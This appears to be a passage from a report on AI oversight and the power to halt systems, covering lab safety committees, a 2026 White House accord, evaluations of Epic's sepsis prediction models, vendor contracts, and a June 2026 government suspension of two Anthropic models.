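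At OpenAI, the internal safety leaders only make recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, has more power. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Because the commitment was made to a state official, this power is harder to remove than one that exists only in company policy. Soon after the restructuring, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask for a delay, but he declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release.

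Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability can become generally available only after a governance body accepts the case that it is safe. How much this restricts releases depends on what counts as "generally available." In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as "experimental" and did not publish the model's safety documentation until weeks later.

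Top executives made most of the decisions to delay releases that companies have disclosed. Anthropic's leaders held back the first version of Claude in 2022, before the company had a scaling policy. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed a publicly downloadable model, saying the company needed more time for safety tests. No company appears to have described a safety officer or committee stopping a release that the chief executive wanted. Such cases may exist, because a company can easily present a forced delay as an ordinary schedule change.

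In this industry, AI researchers and founders hold most of these positions, so the people who judge whether a system is safe enough to release mostly come from the occupation that builds it. They understand the tests better than a lawyer or a privacy officer would, but they are reviewing the work of close colleagues, as the army's mental health staff did when they had no base of their own.

### The White House accord

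On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and board review. Basu (2026) summed up part of the arrangement as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

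The accord had no deadlines at first. In early December the companies agreed to the following dates, according to a White House statement cited in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
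| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

All of these commitments are voluntary. They create jobs for overseers at every company that signed, but none of the five mentions the power to delay, suspend or withdraw a model. The internal team's task is to "monitor," so a company could comply by having the team send reports to the executive in charge of the launch. The list also does not specify the team's qualifications, whom it reports to or what happens if an executive rejects its advice.

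The external auditors should be more independent, but each company hires its own and can presumably replace it. Audits have no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor in December and release several models before receiving any findings. The auditor's occupation is also undecided. An accounting firm would know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, while a specialist testing laboratory would be better at finding out whether a model is dangerous.

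The board committee may be the most important part. Directors can overrule a chief executive, and the bank studies give some reason to think that overseers do better when they can speak to senior people outside management. But the commitment for January is only to aim for a meeting about compliance. A committee could hold that meeting without the power to halt a release, which OpenAI's committee has, and without hearing directly from the staff who tested the model.

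Open Magazine also reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. If a binding version required only teams, auditors and meetings, it might produce the symbolic compliance that Edelman found in equal opportunity offices. To avoid that, it would need to name someone who can hold up a release, limit who can overrule that person, and require a record each time someone does.

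## Halting a system that a vendor controls

Safety staff at an AI developer can at least argue about a model before customers use it. A hospital or bank that buys AI gets a finished product, often as one feature of software it already depends on. To stop such a system, a deployer needs five things:

- knowledge that the software contains AI;
- evidence that the AI is failing on the deployer's own patients or customers;
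- a technical switch that turns off the AI and leaves the rest of the software running;
- a contract that lets the deployer stop at a bearable cost;
- a workable substitute for whatever the AI was doing.

Different departments usually control these, and a gap in any one of them can keep a bad system running.

### Knowing that AI is present

A vendor can add AI to a scheduling or payroll program in a routine update, and staff may notice only a new column on the screen. In Schellman's 2026 survey, 69% of organizations were confident they could govern AI in tools they had not built. But only 36% of boards regularly discussed the risks of third-party AI, and about a third of organizations named those risks a top concern. Schellman sells AI audits, and its summary of the survey gives no sample size.

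The 69% figure measures confidence, and a company can be confident because it doesn't know how much AI it uses. Schellman adds that vendors rarely disclose which AI their tools contain. Large organizations have this problem too. Kaiser's managers told its unions that an inventory of AI tools might not be feasible.

The AI may also come from a company the deployer has no contract with. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, advised companies to look for sales platforms and coding tools that called those models in the background. It also told them to check whether a vendor could keep sending requests to a model they had suspended. Sales staff could otherwise keep using a model through another product after a compliance officer had banned it.

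### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic health records and had 41.3% of the American inpatient market in 2025, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). Around 2018, Epic began offering its customers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, 170 hospitals and care providers adopted it. The Food and Drug Administration did not have to review the model, and no rule required hospitals to report its failures centrally.

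Researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital tested the model on about 38,000 hospitalizations there from 2018 and 2019 and published the results in 2021. Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63, according to Malcom, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

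The model sent alerts about nearly one patient in five, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis. An alert can help most when it flags a patient with sepsis whom doctors have not treated in time, but this happened for only about 7% of patients with sepsis.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of suspending the model. About 2,500 of the hospitalizations involved sepsis, so the model gave a potentially useful warning in about 180 cases and sent alerts about some 7,000 patients. A careful clinician might keep the model for those 180 cases, or might think nurses would help more people without the interruptions, but a purchasing manager has no basis for choosing between these views.

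Much of the gap between the two AUROC figures came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore partly learned to recognize patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan evaluation, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition from his team's.

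Epic told Pew that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients and had ignored two earlier studies. The calibration objection has some merit, because a later version trained on local data did much better. But if a vendor can answer any bad result by blaming the customer's setup, the customer needs its own data scientists to produce evidence the vendor will accept, and many small hospitals don't employ any.

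Later studies mostly supported the Michigan researchers. Patel and colleagues pooled results from 11 sites and got an AUROC of 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 patients in which the model looked accurate mainly because the evaluation included predictions made after testing or treatment had begun. When the researchers kept only the earlier predictions, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

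### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Three studies from 2026 evaluated it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied four health systems that were using it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it silently at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, meaning that no clinician saw its scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) did the same at three hospitals near Boston, but without training the model on the hospitals' own patients.

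| Evaluation | Hospital stays | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13%–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version is clearly better than the original model, which scored only 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients at the four health systems. But most of the patients the new version flags still do not have sepsis, and the AUROC figures in the table probably overstate its performance.

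Most evaluations judge a whole hospital stay by the patient's highest score, but a nurse receives the alerts one at a time. When Tuttle and colleagues judged each prediction separately, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy for noisy alerts, the AUROC fell to 0.53. A false alarm soon after admission could silence the system just as the patient was developing sepsis. Local training would probably help, since Wong, Currey and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when they judged individual predictions over the next 12 hours.

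An executive who wants to keep the model and a nurse who wants it gone could therefore both quote these studies accurately. The three studies measured the model's accuracy, not whether it saves lives. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic pointed to a study at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where doctors and pharmacists worked from the alerts together and outcomes improved. A before-and-after study elsewhere found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in the hospital, but Dutta and colleagues warn that it had a high potential for bias. A hospital that turns the model off may lose some benefit.

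### What hospitals did about it

The first model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. In the best-documented example, the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that daily alerts across the hospitals rose by 43% from the three weeks before the first Covid-19 case to the three weeks after, although the number of patients fell by 35%.

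Michigan's pause was temporary. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that all four of their health systems, including Michigan, used the original model for live alerts until they switched to the new one, and Michigan's data on the new version begin in November 2024. So the hospital whose researchers published the best-known criticism of the model was still using it more than three years later. The paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps the hospital thought a weak alert was better than none, or had found a way to make it tolerable.

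Other hospitals were also slow to switch to the new version. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it and that more than 100 organizations still used the original.

Yale New Haven Health switched from Epic's sepsis model to eCART, a competing product that predicts any serious deterioration, not only sepsis. AgileMD, which sells eCART, reports in its *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024) that Epic's model sent more than 140,000 alerts across Yale's hospitals in the first ten months of 2023 and that staff acknowledged 13% of them. The large comparison that Yale used to choose eCART tested it against general warning scores, including a different Epic product, so it did not show that eCART was better than the sepsis model at finding sepsis.

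Stanford and Mount Sinai brought AI development in-house, partly to test vendors' tools, according to Scientific American. In-house development gives a hospital evidence about how a vendor's tool performs and a possible replacement for it, but few hospitals can afford to do this.

In these cases, it was harder for hospitals to do without the alerts than to turn them off. Hospitals set the alert threshold themselves, so they could raise it or hide the alerts without Epic's permission. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Dependence on a system therefore also makes it harder to collect evidence against it. UC Davis could drop its BioButton sensors more easily because the old monitors were still running.

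A hospital is unlikely to abandon its whole record system over one bad alert, since replacing it can take years and cost a large hospital group hundreds of millions of dollars, and Epic presumably knows this. A customer's real leverage is to refuse the feature or publish how badly it performs. Epic's new version addressed several faults that outside researchers had described, so their papers may have changed the product more than any customer's contract did.

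### What contracts allow

*Who pulls the plug* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that most agreements with AI providers let the provider suspend the service to comply with regulation. It advises customers to find out what remedies they would have if that happened.

Customers seldom need a matching right just to stop using a product, because a hospital can ignore an alert it has paid for. Their problem is that they may have to keep paying, lose support for related features, or lack the records that would justify stopping. Four terms would help:

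- The vendor lists every AI component, including models from other companies, and gives notice before adding one.
- The customer receives logs and performance figures and may share its own test results with other customers.
- The vendor announces updates and lets the customer stay on the old version while testing the new one.
- The customer may switch off one AI feature immediately, at a reduced fee, and keep the rest of the software.

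The contract term on updates matters most for AI that runs on the vendor's computers, because the vendor can replace the model overnight and invalidate the customer's earlier tests. Model contract clauses for public buyers in the European Union, revised in 2025, cover documentation and audits, but they are voluntary.

A national hospital chain may be able to negotiate all four terms, but a small clinic will probably have to accept whatever the vendor offers. The law could give smaller buyers more leverage. Once the EU's AI Act requires deployers to suspend high-risk systems that appear dangerous, a customer can tell a vendor that it needs a working off switch to comply.

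### The June 2026 withdrawal

Governments can also stop a vendor's system, whether or not its customers want that. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public. Only selected organizations could use Mythos 5, a related model with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received a government order barring foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for every customer that day. The company could not separate users by nationality at such short notice.

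Officials feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the government had shown it only a narrow weakness and that other companies' models could do the same things. Anthropic had an interest in calling the problem minor. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order, so outsiders could not easily judge who was right.

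The legal basis was also new, since the Commerce Department had previously advised that using software remotely does not count as an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. On June 26 the department exempted certain "trusted partners," and more than 100 American companies and agencies regained access to Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on July 1, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

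No one appears to have totaled customers' losses from the shutdown. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organizations can have built essential work around it, and Anthropic's older models kept running. The same order a year after release could have done far more damage. MarketScale's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are back* points out that buying the model through several cloud companies would not have helped, because the restriction applied to the model itself.

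The older models created a less obvious risk. Gartner, a research company that advises technology executives, warned them not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback to those models. It told them to choose a replacement for each task based on the task's risk and to pause any work that could not tolerate a weaker model. This is good advice. If a hospital used Fable 5 to summarize patient records, staff would notice an outage at once but might not notice that a different model had started writing the summaries.

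The government and Anthropic could each turn the models off for everyone, while a customer could stop only its own use and could not keep a model running. A company that runs a downloadable model on its own computers has more control, but it must also test and maintain the model itself. The shutdown gave no new power to the people who oversee AI inside customer organizations, because neither the order nor the restoration depended on anything they had observed.

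The export restrictions may still help ethics officers indirectly. Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy* urged technology chiefs to pay for minimum backup options. A chief information officer who would not fund a backup to address an ethics officer's concerns might fund one to prepare for the next government order. The same backup would make it much easier to suspend a model voluntarily.

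### Connecting the people who see failures with the people who can act

The occupations with power over vendors are mostly far from the system's mistakes.

| Occupation | What it can do | When it is likely to learn that the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Refuse a product, set conditions or decline to renew | At renewal, if someone tells them |
| IT | Change thresholds, hide alerts or cut a connection | Immediately for an outage; seldom for a wrong answer |
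| Security | Cut off access during an attack | When the fault involves an intrusion or a leak |
| Legal | Enforce or end the contract | After a complaint or claim |
| Data scientists | Measure the fault and recommend a remedy | Within months, if the records are good |
| Nurses, loan officers and other users | Override single outputs, where the rules allow it, and complain | Often on the first shift |

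Michigan connected the two ends of this table unusually well when it acted on its nurses' complaints. Singh, a physician who studies prediction models, headed the hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee, according to Michigan Medicine. A hospital without such a person or committee could have left the complaints in an IT support queue.

An automatic trigger could do part of this work. For example, a hospital could agree in advance to pause the alerts if the share of patients setting them off doubled. Across the 24 hospitals in the Covid-19 study, that share was about 9% before the pandemic, 15% two weeks after the first case and 21% a week later. The rule would have paused the alerts at 18%, in roughly the same week that Michigan did. Nurses' complaints there led to a pause about as soon as a trigger would have, but a trigger would also protect hospitals where nurses are afraid to complain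 or nobody reads the complaints.

A trigger that counts alerts would not have helped Adam Hart's patient, because a single dangerous alert does not change the total. For such faults, users need a direct way to reach someone who can turn the alert off. A hospital could authorize the IT manager on call to hide an alert for one group of patients, such as those on dialysis, for 72 hours if a nurse and a physician both ask. A clinical committee would then have to extend or end the pause. This arrangement would not require IT to make a medical judgment or the nurse to know how the software works.

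Procurement has the most leverage before it signs or renews a contract, but by renewal the people who dealt with the failures may have forgotten the details or left. If the hospital kept a short written reason for each override, procurement could bring several years of them to the negotiation and ask for a fix, a lower price or a separate switch. For a new product, Mass General Brigham's silent test offers a better opportunity, because clinicians and data scientists can compare the scores with patient outcomes before anyone depends on the alerts.
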